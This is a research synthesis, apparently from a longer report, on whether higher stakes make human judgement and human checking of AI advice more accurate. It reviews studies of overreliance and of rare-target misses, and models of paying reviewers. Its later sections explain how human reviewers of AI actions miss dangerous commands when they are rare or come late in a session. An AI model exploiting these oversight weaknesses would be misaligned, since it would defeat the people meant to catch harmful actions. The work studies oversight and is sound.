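The stakes of baseball players' decisions also change from moment to moment. Bhattacharya and Howard studied the choice between a fastball and a slower pitch in nearly seven million pitches. The pitcher wants to surprise the batter, and the batter wants to guess correctly. If both played perfectly, the two kinds of pitch would work equally well in any situation, because otherwise the pitcher should throw more of whichever works better.

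In practice, fastballs gave the pitcher's team a slightly better chance of winning than other pitches when there were no strikes, and a slightly worse chance when there were two. The difference was less than a tenth of a percentage point per pitch. Bhattacharya and Howard argue that players could in principle work out the best mix for every situation, but that doing so would take more mental effort than it is worth. They estimate that taking everything into account would require effort equivalent to about $9,755 per pitch, and that pitchers actually put in the equivalent of about $233.

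When the stakes were highest, the gap between the two kinds of pitch was small enough to be due to chance, which suggests that players came closer to the best mix. But the gap didn't shrink steadily as the stakes rose, and it didn't narrow significantly under another common measure of leverage. Bhattacharya and Howard acknowledge that they hadn't registered their analysis in advance, which left them free to choose among measures and cut-offs. Their test also can't show whether any single pitch was right. The result is at most modest evidence that experienced players choose better when they know a moment is important.

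### Contestants on game shows

Game shows offer people very large sums, but few studies of them compare high stakes with low ones. In *The Price Is Right, but Are the Bids?* (1996), Jonathan Berk and colleagues studied an American show in which four contestants take turns guessing the price of a product. The closest guess that isn't too high wins. The last contestant can therefore do well simply by bidding one dollar more than a rival or, if all the other guesses seem too high, by bidding one dollar. Many last bidders did neither. The study shows that people can still make a simple mistake when a valuable prize is at stake, but not whether they would make it more often with a smaller prize.

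Thierry Post and colleagues came closer to comparing high stakes with low ones in *Deal or No Deal?* (2008). Contestants in the Netherlands, Germany and the United States chose repeatedly between a certain sum and a gamble on the prizes still in play, which went up to €5 million in the Dutch show. They took more risks after either very bad or very good luck earlier in the game, although only the remaining prizes should have mattered. Students who played for far smaller prizes in a classroom behaved in much the same way. However, the students and contestants were different people in different settings. Someone who becomes bolder after a loss may also feel differently about risk rather than be making an error, so the study is better evidence that a habit persists at high stakes than that an error does.

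### Juries and harsher punishment

Courts make some of the most serious decisions, but researchers usually can't check whether a verdict was correct. They can still see whether verdicts change when the punishment does.

*How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts* (2018), by Anna Bindler and Randi Hjalmarsson, uses records from 1715 to 1900 from the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. During the nineteenth century, Parliament abolished the death penalty for different crimes at different times, so Bindler and Hjalmarsson could compare verdicts for crimes that had just stopped being punishable by death with verdicts for crimes whose punishment hadn't changed. They also looked at verdicts during the American Revolution, when Britain temporarily stopped sending convicts overseas.

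Juries generally became harsher when the expected punishment became milder, and ending the death penalty for a crime had an especially large and lasting effect. Juries had been more reluctant to convict when a conviction could lead to a hanging. Some had openly misstated the facts, for example by valuing stolen goods just below the amount that made a theft a capital crime.

This is good evidence that the stakes moved the threshold. A higher threshold protects more innocent defendants and lets more guilty ones go free, which many people would consider right when the punishment is death. The records can't show whether jurors also became better at telling the guilty from the innocent, because nobody knows who was guilty. The cases may also have changed, because victims may have been more willing to prosecute once conviction no longer meant death.

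### Wrongful convictions in capital cases

In *Kansas v. Marsh*, a 2006 death-penalty case in the US Supreme Court, Justice Antonin Scalia made a legal version of the claim that people get it right when the stakes are large enough. He argued that courts examine capital cases especially closely and that wrongful convictions are extremely rare. He cited an error rate of 0.027%, calculated by dividing an estimated number of wrongful convictions by the number of all felony convictions. But most known exonerations are for murder and rape, while most felonies are lesser crimes that nobody reinvestigates, so the true rate could be much higher.

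The law professor Samuel Gross had argued the opposite in *The Risks of Death* (1996). In a murder case, the victim can't testify, the police are under great pressure to find someone, and the real killer has a strong reason to blame another person. So the seriousness that makes people try harder can also make the evidence worse before it reaches a jury. American courts also exclude jurors who would never impose a death sentence, and those who remain may be more willing to convict.

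Gross and colleagues later estimated, in *Rate of False Conviction of Criminal Defendants Who Are Sentenced to Death* (2014), that at least 4.1% of people sentenced to death are innocent. Courts had exonerated 1.6% of those sentenced between 1973 and 2004. But many others had left death row after their sentences were reduced to life in prison, and lawyers then had much less reason to keep investigating their cases. Gross and colleagues used survival analysis, a method medical researchers use when some patients leave a study early, to estimate how many would have been exonerated if all of them had remained under threat of execution.

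James Liebman and colleagues reported a much higher figure in *A Broken System* (2000), but for a different measure. They found that courts had identified serious errors, such as failures by the defence lawyer or faulty jury instructions, in 68% of the death sentences they fully reviewed between 1973 and 1995. Critics objected that many of these errors affected only the sentence, and that a new trial doesn't mean the defendant was innocent. Of the defendants Liebman's team could trace after a reversal at a later stage of review, 7% were found not guilty of the capital crime.

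These figures don't show whether higher stakes made verdicts more or less accurate. That would require an error rate for similar cases with lower stakes, which nobody has checked as thoroughly for mistakes. The extra scrutiny after a death sentence makes errors easier to find, so more known errors doesn't necessarily mean more errors occurred. The evidence does show that serious errors persist even when a life is at stake and many professionals are involved, and that much of the protection against them can come from later review rather than greater care by the first people to decide.

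### Judges deciding on bail

Some decisions can be checked against what happened next. American judges decide whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail or at home, and in New York they are supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant won't return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues examined hundreds of thousands of these decisions and trained an algorithm to predict that risk from information available at the hearing.

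Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court if released. Kleinberg and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing strict and lenient judges, who received similar cases. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, used the algorithm to pick the riskiest, and worked out what would have happened if those people had been jailed. They estimated that the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the jail population by up to 41.9% with no more crime.

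A judge whose only error was the threshold would release too many or too few people, but would still release the safest first. The algorithm did better with the same number of releases, so the judges' larger problem was telling risky defendants from safe ones. They released about half of the riskiest 1% of defendants while jailing others who were much safer. Some of the difference could reflect other aims, such as keeping people in work, although Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm did better under several definitions of harm.

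The judges made these decisions regularly, with serious consequences for defendants and possible victims, yet the study shows that their decisions could have been much better. One likely reason is that judges hear little about the results. They may learn of a terrible crime by someone they released, but they never find out which of the people they jailed would have caused no trouble. The study didn't compare more serious hearings with less serious ones, so it doesn't show whether the stakes improved the judges' decisions.

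### Radiologists looking for pneumonia

Doctors who read X-rays face a similar choice between two kinds of error. David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu studied radiologists in American veterans' hospitals in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (2022). Patients got their radiologist more or less by chance, so each radiologist saw a similar mix of cases. The researchers counted a case as missed if the radiologist didn't report pneumonia and the patient turned out to have it within days.

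Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more cases of it. If radiologists differed only in caution, those who diagnosed it more often would have missed fewer, so some must be worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones. The researchers estimated that differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in how often radiologists diagnosed pneumonia.

The radiologists treated a missed case as worse than a false alarm, which is reasonable because untreated pneumonia can kill. Almog and colleagues note that less skilled radiologists were more likely to diagnose pneumonia in a healthy patient. Reporting a doubtful case is often the safer choice for someone who can't read an X-ray well.

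This study didn't vary the stakes either. But in its model, a radiologist who came to see missed cases as even more harmful would report more patients as sick without getting better at reading X-rays. A hospital that counted only missed cases would mistake this for better judgement.

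## Experiments in which people check an AI system's advice at higher stakes

An overseer often starts with an AI system's answer and has to decide whether to accept it, whereas umpires, jurors and radiologists have to reach their own judgement. When more is at stake, the overseer can work harder on the problem, examine the advice more closely, or just rely on whichever source seems safer.

Researchers have rarely varied the stakes in experiments of this kind. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which people recruited online made decisions with AI help. Of these, 52 mentioned bonuses, usually without explaining the amount, and only 12 discussed how the incentives might have affected the results.

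### Measuring reliance on advice

People with an AI adviser can err by accepting wrong advice, which is called overreliance, or by rejecting right advice, which is called underreliance.

To measure both, researchers often ask people to answer alone, then show them the AI's answer and let them change their mind. They look at the cases in which the two answers differ:

- Relative AI reliance covers cases in which the person was wrong and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person switches to the AI's answer.
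- Relative self-reliance covers cases in which the person was right and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person keeps their own answer.

When there are only two possible answers, someone who always copies the AI scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance. Someone who switches at random in 60% of disagreements scores 0.6 and 0.4. So if the two scores add up to about 1, the person can't tell when to switch, however often they do. Getting better at telling when to switch would raise the sum, while becoming more or less willing to switch would raise one score and lower the other.

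Haduong and Smith (2024) used these measures in *Raising the Stakes* and concluded that people rely on AI more appropriately when more is at stake. They asked online workers whether hotel reviews were genuine or written to deceive. Some workers earned a fixed fee. Others started with a possible bonus and lost part of it for each error, either 80 cents out of $2 or 10 cents out of $1, depending on the set of reviews.

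In both experiments, accuracy was 48% to 49% in every condition, no better than tossing a coin. The first experiment had 85 participants. The second had 76, and the screen also highlighted the words behind the AI's prediction.

The improvement in the first experiment was that people switched to right advice slightly more often on the high-stakes reviews than people on a fixed fee did. The effect size was 0.023, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means every score in one group is higher than every score in the other. With 85 people, a difference that small would normally be far from statistically significant, which suggests the tests treated each decision as independent. Haduong and Smith also report that people resisted wrong advice more often when the stakes were higher. This gap arose because people resisted it less on the low-stakes reviews, while on the high-stakes ones they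 resisted it about as often as people on a fixed fee.

The design also left little room for accuracy to improve. The AI was wrong about half the reviews in the experiment, so accuracy would also have been about 50% if people had copied it every time. To do better, they had to work out which predictions were wrong, and they evidently couldn't. The results may not even describe typical online workers, because Haduong and Smith rejected about 75% of submissions for inattention or for using AI to answer the open questions.

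### Deciding whether to check

Higher stakes helped more clearly when people could check the AI's answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, showed people mazes with four possible exits and an AI's suggestion of which was correct. They attribute overreliance to people weighing the effort of checking the suggestion against the reward, since accepting it takes no effort.

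Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and anyone who traces the path will find the right exit. Copying the AI earns the reward on 80% of mazes and checking earns it on all of them, so checking adds a fifth of the reward on average. That is 0.2 cents per maze if a right answer pays 1 cent, and 10 cents if it pays 50 cents, which is still low pay if the maze takes two minutes. The gain shrinks as the AI makes fewer errors.

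Vasconcelos and colleagues had each of 114 people solve large mazes for 1 cent per maze in one half of the experiment and 50 cents per maze in the other. People accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions when the reward was higher. The estimated effect was 0.93 (95% interval 0.41 to 1.46), apparently in log-odds, which would mean that the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about two-fifths as high at the higher reward. But because the reward was fifty times larger, the expected loss from accepting wrong suggestions was still at least twenty times larger.

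Making the answer easier to check had a larger effect. Half the participants saw the AI's proposed route drawn on the maze, and the route ran through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. The estimated effect was 2.47, which would cut the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion to about a twelfth. In the team's other experiments, written directions such as "left, up, right" didn't help, presumably because following them was about as much work as solving the maze. When the drawn route changed colour after crossing a wall, people accepted no wrong suggestions, although only 15 people saw that version.

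These explanations always exposed the AI's mistakes, which is more than most real explanations do. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos says that developers have few techniques that make checking an answer much less work than doing the task. The bonus result also covers only the mazes that the AI got wrong. This matters less for mazes than it would for other tasks, because someone who distrusts the AI can find the right exit instead of guessing.

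### Longer deliberation and more overreliance

When the answer was harder to check, people who took longer did no better. Johnson (2026), in another paper called *Raising the Stakes*, asked 52 people to diagnose an invented disease in computer-generated creatures made of blocks. A creature was ill if its "X-ray" showed at least two symptoms from a list. Participants diagnosed 40 X-rays alone, then saw them again in a different order with an AI's diagnosis, which was right for 28.

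In the low-stakes group, the disease was mild and participants could earn a bonus of £1.50. In the high-stakes group, it was life-threatening, the treatment was invasive, and the bonus was £4.50. With the AI's help, the high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis than the low-stakes group but was no more accurate, and accepted wrong advice more often.

| Typical participant (median) | Low stakes | High stakes |
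|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI when it was right | 61% | 67% |
| Switched to the AI when it was wrong | 58% | 67% |

The table covers only X-rays on which the person had first disagreed with the AI. Both groups were about as likely to switch when the AI was wrong as when it was right, so they could hardly tell which advice to follow. The high-stakes group may have followed the AI slightly more often, but neither difference in the table is statistically significant. The percentages are also rough, because each person saw only 12 wrong diagnoses from the AI and had already got some of those X-rays wrong alone.

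In the low-stakes group, people who took one standard deviation longer had about three times the odds of keeping a right answer when the AI disagreed (an odds ratio of 3.09). In the high-stakes group, taking longer was associated with practically no difference in those odds (3.09 × 0.32, or 0.99). Johnson reports that people in the high-stakes group deferred to wrong advice more as they took longer, which is a stronger conclusion than these figures support.

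Johnson raised the accuracy target along with the bonus. The low-stakes group had to get 75% right for the full bonus and at least 60% for part of it, while the high-stakes group needed 90% for the full bonus and at least 75% for part of it. Someone who always copied the AI would have got 70% right, enough for part of the small bonus but none of the large one. To reach 90%, they would have had to catch 8 of the AI's 12 errors without rejecting any right advice. People may have relied on the AI because they thought they couldn't reach the target, rather than because a right answer was worth more.

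The high-stakes group may not have thought the task was more important, since both groups typically rated its importance at 5 out of 5. The groups were also small, with 24 and 28 people, so a difference would have had to be about 0.8 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is four times the typical effect of pay on the Cognitive Reflection Test. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that higher stakes increase overreliance, though it shows that people can take longer without any visible gain.

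### Wrong advice and the option to say "I don't know"

A much larger set of experiments found that money made people somewhat less dependent on bad advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. They were asked questions that a language model, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, and the researchers had chosen the questions for that reason.

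In the first two experiments, with nothing at stake, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions. People who could ask the AI declined only 6% and 3%. The other three experiments had about 2,500 participants. Half of them had money at stake, gaining 10 cents for a right answer, losing 10 cents for a wrong one, and getting nothing for declining. The table shows how the results changed when money was at stake.

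| How people got the AI's answer | Right, without AI | Right, with AI | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request | 28% → 33% | 10% → 17% | 17% → 21% | 1% → 2% |
| On request, with payment reminders | 28% → 27% | 11% → 16% | 32% → 41% | 2% → 8% |
| Automatically, with payment reminders | 27% → 27% | 7% → 14% | 35% → 39% | 1% → 7% |

People consulted the AI less when money was at stake. On average, they consulted it on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in one experiment, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in another. They also got more answers right, even when the AI's answer appeared automatically, but they still did much worse than people without AI.

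People who had AI advice, with money at stake, answered between 76% and 81% of the questions wrong, which implies an average loss of about 6 cents per question. People without AI lost about 1 cent per question. Anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

Most people with AI probably thought answering was worth the risk. A right answer gained as much as a wrong one lost, so any answer with more than a 50% chance of being right was worth giving. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with AI rated theirs at about 74 out of 100 when money was at stake, compared with 38 for people without AI. If people with AI took that rating as their chance of being right, they had good reason to answer.

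Under this payment rule, an answer would be worth giving at above 50% confidence whether the gain and loss were $10 or $1,000, though larger sums might make people check more carefully or fear losing more. An overseer usually needs a higher cutoff, because a wrong approval can do far more harm than a right one does good. If the harm is 99 times the benefit, the overseer should be more than 99% sure before approving, and an overconfident overseer could still approve too often.

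Since nearly all the advice was wrong, the experiments can't show whether money made people better at recognising bad advice or more suspicious of all advice. Such suspicion would hurt people who used a more accurate AI. Marcoccia and colleagues found that several newer models often answered these questions correctly, except for the hardest one.

### Learning which advice to follow

An experiment needs both right and wrong advice to distinguish good judgement from general suspicion. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test and let them consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others.

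Shaw and Nave's first experiment had 359 participants and no bonuses. Participants without AI got 46% of the puzzles right. Those with access to AI got 71% right when its answer was correct and 32% when it was wrong. When people asked the chatbot and got a wrong answer, they accepted it about 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical acceptance "cognitive surrender".

In another experiment, half of the 450 participants could earn 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer. These participants also found out immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right.

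| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Right advice rejected | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| *d′* | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Right answers when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Right answers without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People with the bonus and feedback rejected more wrong advice and less right advice, so they didn't just become more suspicious. If we treat rejected wrong advice as a hit and rejected right advice as a false alarm, *d′* rises from about 0.3 to 1.2. This is the clearest sign in any of these experiments that people got better at telling wrong advice from right. But the rejection rates cover only puzzles on which people consulted the AI, and the bonus and feedback may have changed when they consulted it.

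The experiment also can't show how much of the improvement came from the money. Feedback showed people when they had got a puzzle wrong, which could teach them both that the AI was unreliable and that the obvious answer was often wrong. On the puzzle that people solved without AI, money and feedback together raised accuracy by 22 percentage points. In Nairobi, a bonus of a month's income with no feedback raised scores on the same kind of test by only 10 points. The participants and questions differed, but 20 cents and a lottery ticket are unlikely to have helped more than a month's income, so much of the improvement probably came from feedback.

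Even with the bonus and feedback, people accepted most of the AI's wrong advice. They got 45.5% of the puzzles right when the AI was wrong, compared with 64.2% without its help.

Shaw and Nave tested time pressure separately. When people had AI available, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle lowered their accuracy from 52% to 39%, but there was no reliable evidence that it changed how well they distinguished right advice from wrong. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were better at resisting wrong advice, which fits the idea that effort helps most when someone has the skill to find the answer.

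### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in too many ways for one explanation to account for them all. But their results broadly vary with how easily people could check the answer.

| Experiment | People | Lower and higher stakes | How people could check | Result of higher stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | 114 | 1 cent or 50 cents per maze | Trace the path | Accepted less wrong advice |
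| Shaw and Nave | 450 | Nothing, or 20 cents, a lottery entry and feedback | Work through the puzzle | Followed advice more selectively |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | 2,508 | Nothing, or 10 cents won or lost | Remember the film or search elsewhere | More right answers, but most still wrong |
| Johnson | 52 | £1.50, or £4.50 with a higher target | Judge several unfamiliar symptoms | Slower, no more accurate |
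| Haduong and Smith | 161 | Fixed fee, or a loss of 10 or 80 cents per error | Look for signs of deception | No more accurate |

This pattern matches the laboratory results for people working alone, in which pay helped more when people could check their answers. But only a few studies support it, and both experiments that found no gain in accuracy were small. The experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues had about 200 people in each group, enough to detect a difference of less than 0.3 standard deviations with 80% probability.

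How researchers raised the stakes also affects what their results show. Marcoccia and colleagues compared some reward with none, as did Shaw and Nave. That comparison tests whether having a reward helps, but not what would happen if an existing reward became ten times larger. Vasconcelos and colleagues come closest to testing that, because they changed only the size of the reward for each maze.

All the sums were small. Participants in the film experiments could win or lose at most 60 cents. The maze solvers could earn about $4 at the higher rate, and Johnson's larger bonus was £4.50. Nobody risked harming a patient, a client or their own career. In an earlier experiment cited by Kaur and colleagues, the amount at stake made no difference to people's trust in an AI model, but the researchers warned that they had tested only a limited range of stakes. The experiments therefore can't rule out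 that people would check much better if they could lose a month's pay or their job, but they give little reason to expect this when people have no good way to check.

Studies disagree partly about whether incentives make people rely more or less on a formula or algorithm. In the experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, people who earned money for right answers tended to abandon a useful formula for their own judgement. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2026) found the opposite with almost 1,500 people who estimated prices with an algorithm's help. People relied on the algorithm more when their pay depended on their own performance or on beating others than when they earned a fixed amount.

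When getting the right answer matters to them, people may rely more on whichever source they think is more accurate. That would explain why pay increased reliance in Greiner and colleagues' study and reduced it in the film experiments, but none of these studies tested the idea directly. More reliance is an improvement only if the advice is better than the person's own judgement, so an overseer needs to know when it isn't.

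### Nurses and misleading predictions

Most of these participants were online workers doing unfamiliar tasks. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods describe their experiment in nursing, a profession in which mistakes can kill. In the experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient.

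Participants saw the patient's vital signs and test results in every case. In some cases they also saw an AI's estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, notes marking the most relevant data, or both. The researchers judged performance by whether participants were more concerned about patients who went on to have an emergency than about those who didn't.

When the AI's predictions were most accurate, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse, often on cases that nurses without AI handled easily. A fall of 100% means participants were no more concerned about the emergencies than about the other patients, and a larger fall means they were more concerned about the other patients.

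The experiment didn't vary the stakes. The cases were historical, most participants were undergraduates taking part through a course, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a nurse would respond to the same prediction on a ward, where a patient might die.

But caring more about the patient might not be enough. The researchers argue that participants didn't lack effort or consciously defer to the AI. Further analysis suggested that participants couldn't reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong. In that case, more effort would help only if it led them to evidence they could interpret well enough to overrule the AI.

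Much of that evidence was already on the screen. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that participants followed wrong predictions even when the data on the screen didn't support them. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo says overwhelmed any effect the notes had. In the mazes, a wrong route visibly ran through a wall, but the nurses had to weigh vital signs against a confidently presented number, and nothing on the screen marked the contradiction.

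## When dangerous cases are rare and not marked as dangerous

In most of the experiments so far, people knew what a right answer was worth, and difficult cases came up often. An overseer of a reliable AI system may approve thousands of harmless actions before a dangerous one appears, and it may look like all the others. Airport screeners and radiologists have long worked under similar conditions, so psychologists have studied the problem mostly by asking people to search pictures.

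### Missing what is hardly ever there

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for targets in simulated baggage images, and varied how many of the images contained one. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that researchers have since found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and in drivers looking out for hazards.

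Although the miss rate quadrupled when targets were rare, people missed fewer targets in total, about 0.3 per 100 images compared with 3.5 when targets were common. Expecting to find nothing may therefore be sensible for someone who only wants to be right as often as possible, but it is a bad policy when missing a bomb does far more harm than searching a bag unnecessarily.

People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs used data from millions of searches in a baggage-screening game. Players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They spotted these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the rare items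 may have been harder to recognise. But an overseer could easily do the same, catching familiar kinds of dangerous command and missing a kind that has never come up before.

### A higher threshold, or less attention

People might miss rare targets because they get worse at telling them from harmless objects, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Most of the evidence supports the second explanation, a higher threshold for reporting, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). When targets become rare, misses increase and false alarms usually decrease, while people's ability to tell targets from harmless objects stays much the same. The paper also describes a second threshold for how long people search before answering that nothing is there.

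The problem has proved hard to fix, though it ought to be easy if it is mainly one of thresholds. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task in 2007, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The only change that helped people find more rare targets was interrupting the long stretches when targets were rare with short bursts when targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. This also produced more false alarms, as a lower threshold would.

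Feedback can also make the problem worse. When targets are rare, people who are told after every image whether they were right keep learning that there was nothing to find. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which people became reluctant to report rare targets only when they got such feedback. Most overseers never hear whether an approval was correct, so the laboratory figures may exaggerate the effect on them. But they probably learn much the same thing from a long run of approvals after which nothing goes wrong.

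Some misses have less to do with judgement. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that people get used to answering "no" and do so too hastily. They reported that people missed few rare targets when they could correct their answers. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of the images and attributed the misses to wandering attention. According to *Errors in visual search*, misses of clearly visible targets may be almost completely random and hard to reduce except by spending more time and attention.

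These misses resemble lapses, and they need a different remedy than a high threshold does. Being able to take back the last answer would help an overseer who approves a command by reflex, if the command is reversible, but not one who read the command and thought it was probably fine.

Higher rewards seem to help people find rare targets, but only to a limited extent. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when all targets carried the same reward. But when reward and rarity had opposing effects, the effect of rarity was stronger. Rewarding people for finding a particular target also requires someone to know in advance what the target is, and nobody can name every harmful thing an AI system might do.

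### Radiologists at work and in a test

Three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have it, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether this rarity matters in a real clinic. The researchers slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into an urban hospital's normal screening work, spreading them over nine months so that cancer would remain about as rare as usual. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a separate session, where half of the cases had cancer.

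In *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, radiologists missed 30% of a set of cancers during normal work and 12% of the same cancers in a later session. Higher stakes can't explain the improvement, because as far as the radiologists knew, a miss during normal work could have led to a patient's death, whereas the later session presumably affected nobody's treatment.

The comparison is imperfect because people may concentrate harder in a test than on an ordinary working day, and because miss rates don't measure how many healthy women the radiologists would have called back. Still, this is some of the best evidence that even experts miss a larger share of cases when those cases are rare, despite the serious consequences of a miss.

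*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that miss rates for baggage screeners have reached 95%. But there is no comparison figure for when weapons were common, so the 95% doesn't show how much rarity contributed to the misses.

### Attention over a long session

People also tend to miss more the longer they watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. According to *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026), a researcher who works safely at nine in the morning may be much less safe at nine at night. Older vigilance experiments mostly used signals that soon disappeared, so people could miss one through a moment's inattention. But an X-ray stays in view until the radiologist moves on, and a permission request stays on the screen until someone answers it. Brief lapses might therefore matter less for overseers than for people watching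 for brief signals.

In the Anthropic test that planted one dangerous command in each session, testers were nevertheless much less likely to block the command when it came later. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. An automated check blocked the same share of dangerous commands whether they came early or late.

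Tiredness may not be the only reason. By then the testers had seen at least 50 harmless requests, so they had good reason to expect another. Testers who click through requests without reading them also probably reach 50 sooner, so the late group may have included more careless people from the start. An overseer who reviews requests all day can both get tired and increasingly expect nothing to be wrong. The overseer also can't save attention for the important requests, as the umpires may do for important calls, without knowing which ones they are.

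### Ten thousand actions, five of them dangerous

Suppose an AI system takes 10,000 actions, of which 5 are dangerous. Letting a dangerous action through costs $10,000, and blocking a good one costs $10 in lost time. The table shows the results when a reviewer with a *d′* of 2, as in the earlier example, uses different thresholds for blocking. The figures are averages, so they include fractions of an action.

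| Reviewer | Dangerous actions missed (of 5) | Good actions blocked (of 9,995) | Cost of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 5 | 0 | $50,000 |
| Blocks 0.1% of good actions | 4.3 | 10 | $43,200 |
| Blocks 1% of good actions | 3.1 | 100 | $32,400 |
| Blocks 16% of good actions | 0.8 | 1,586 | $23,800 |

The reviewer who approves everything makes only 5 errors in 10,000 decisions, by far the lowest error rate in the table, but causes the most harm. A reviewer who grows less suspicious because danger is rare, as people did in the search experiments, moves towards approving everything. An organisation that judged reviewers by the share of decisions they got right would push them further that way.

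The reviewer in the bottom row does the most good but rarely catches a dangerous action. They block about 380 good actions for every dangerous one, and each mistaken block is likely to annoy somebody. If a proper check takes a minute, they spend about 40 hours checking for each dangerous action they catch. At $50 an hour, checking all 10,000 actions costs the organisation about $8,300 and reduces the cost of errors by about $26,000, so the checking is well worth it. But the reviewer does the tedious work and receives the complaints without getting any of the money saved.

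Raising the stakes makes the conflict worse. If a missed dangerous action cost $100,000, the cheapest policy for this reviewer would block about 42% of good actions. Reducing the number of actions the reviewer has to consider may be more practical.

### Paying people to look for rare errors

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that better AI makes it more expensive to keep people attentive. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to Knowledge at Wharton's summary of their research. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) make a more general argument that includes Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case.

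In this model, the AI gives a wrong answer with probability *p*. A person who checks it with effort *e* catches an error with probability *q*(*e*), so the final answer is wrong with probability *p*(1 − *q*(*e*)). Checking places a burden *c*(*e*) on the person, in time and tedium. The employer can't see how hard the person is checking, and pays *R* for each correct answer.

Extra effort makes a difference only when the AI has made an error. A little more effort therefore raises the person's expected pay by *R* × *p* × the resulting increase in *q*. The person stops adding effort when the extra pay no longer makes up for the extra tedium:

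*R* × *p* × *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*)

Here *q*′ and *c*′ are the increases in *q* and *c* from a little more effort. If the AI improves so that *p* falls to a tenth of its previous value, *R* has to rise tenfold to keep the person working as hard as before.

Suppose a careful check takes effort the reviewer values at 50 cents and catches 80% of the AI's errors. If the AI is wrong once in 10 answers, checking makes a correct result 8 percentage points more likely, so the reviewer must be paid at least $6.25 per correct result for checking to be worthwhile (0.50 / 0.08). If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 answers, that rises to $625, and the employer has to pay it for almost every answer because almost every result is correct.

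At that price, the employer would pay for checking only if each error cost more than about $780,000. Yet the check takes only 50 cents' worth of effort, so it would be worth doing whenever an error cost more than $625. When an error costs between those two amounts, the employer does better to rely on the AI and accept occasional failures, even though both sides could gain from careful checking. According to Knowledge at Wharton, other rational responses are to delay adopting the better AI or to choose a less reliable one that keeps people engaged.

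Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment scheme based only on accuracy, including spot checks and bonuses for a good overall record, the pay needed to sustain any given effort grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. It may grow much more slowly than in the simple scheme. For a person who doesn't mind risk, their general result guarantees only growth in proportion to log(1/*p*), which triples when *p* falls from one in 10 to one in 1,000. The hundredfold increase applies to payments that rise linearly with the number of correct answers.

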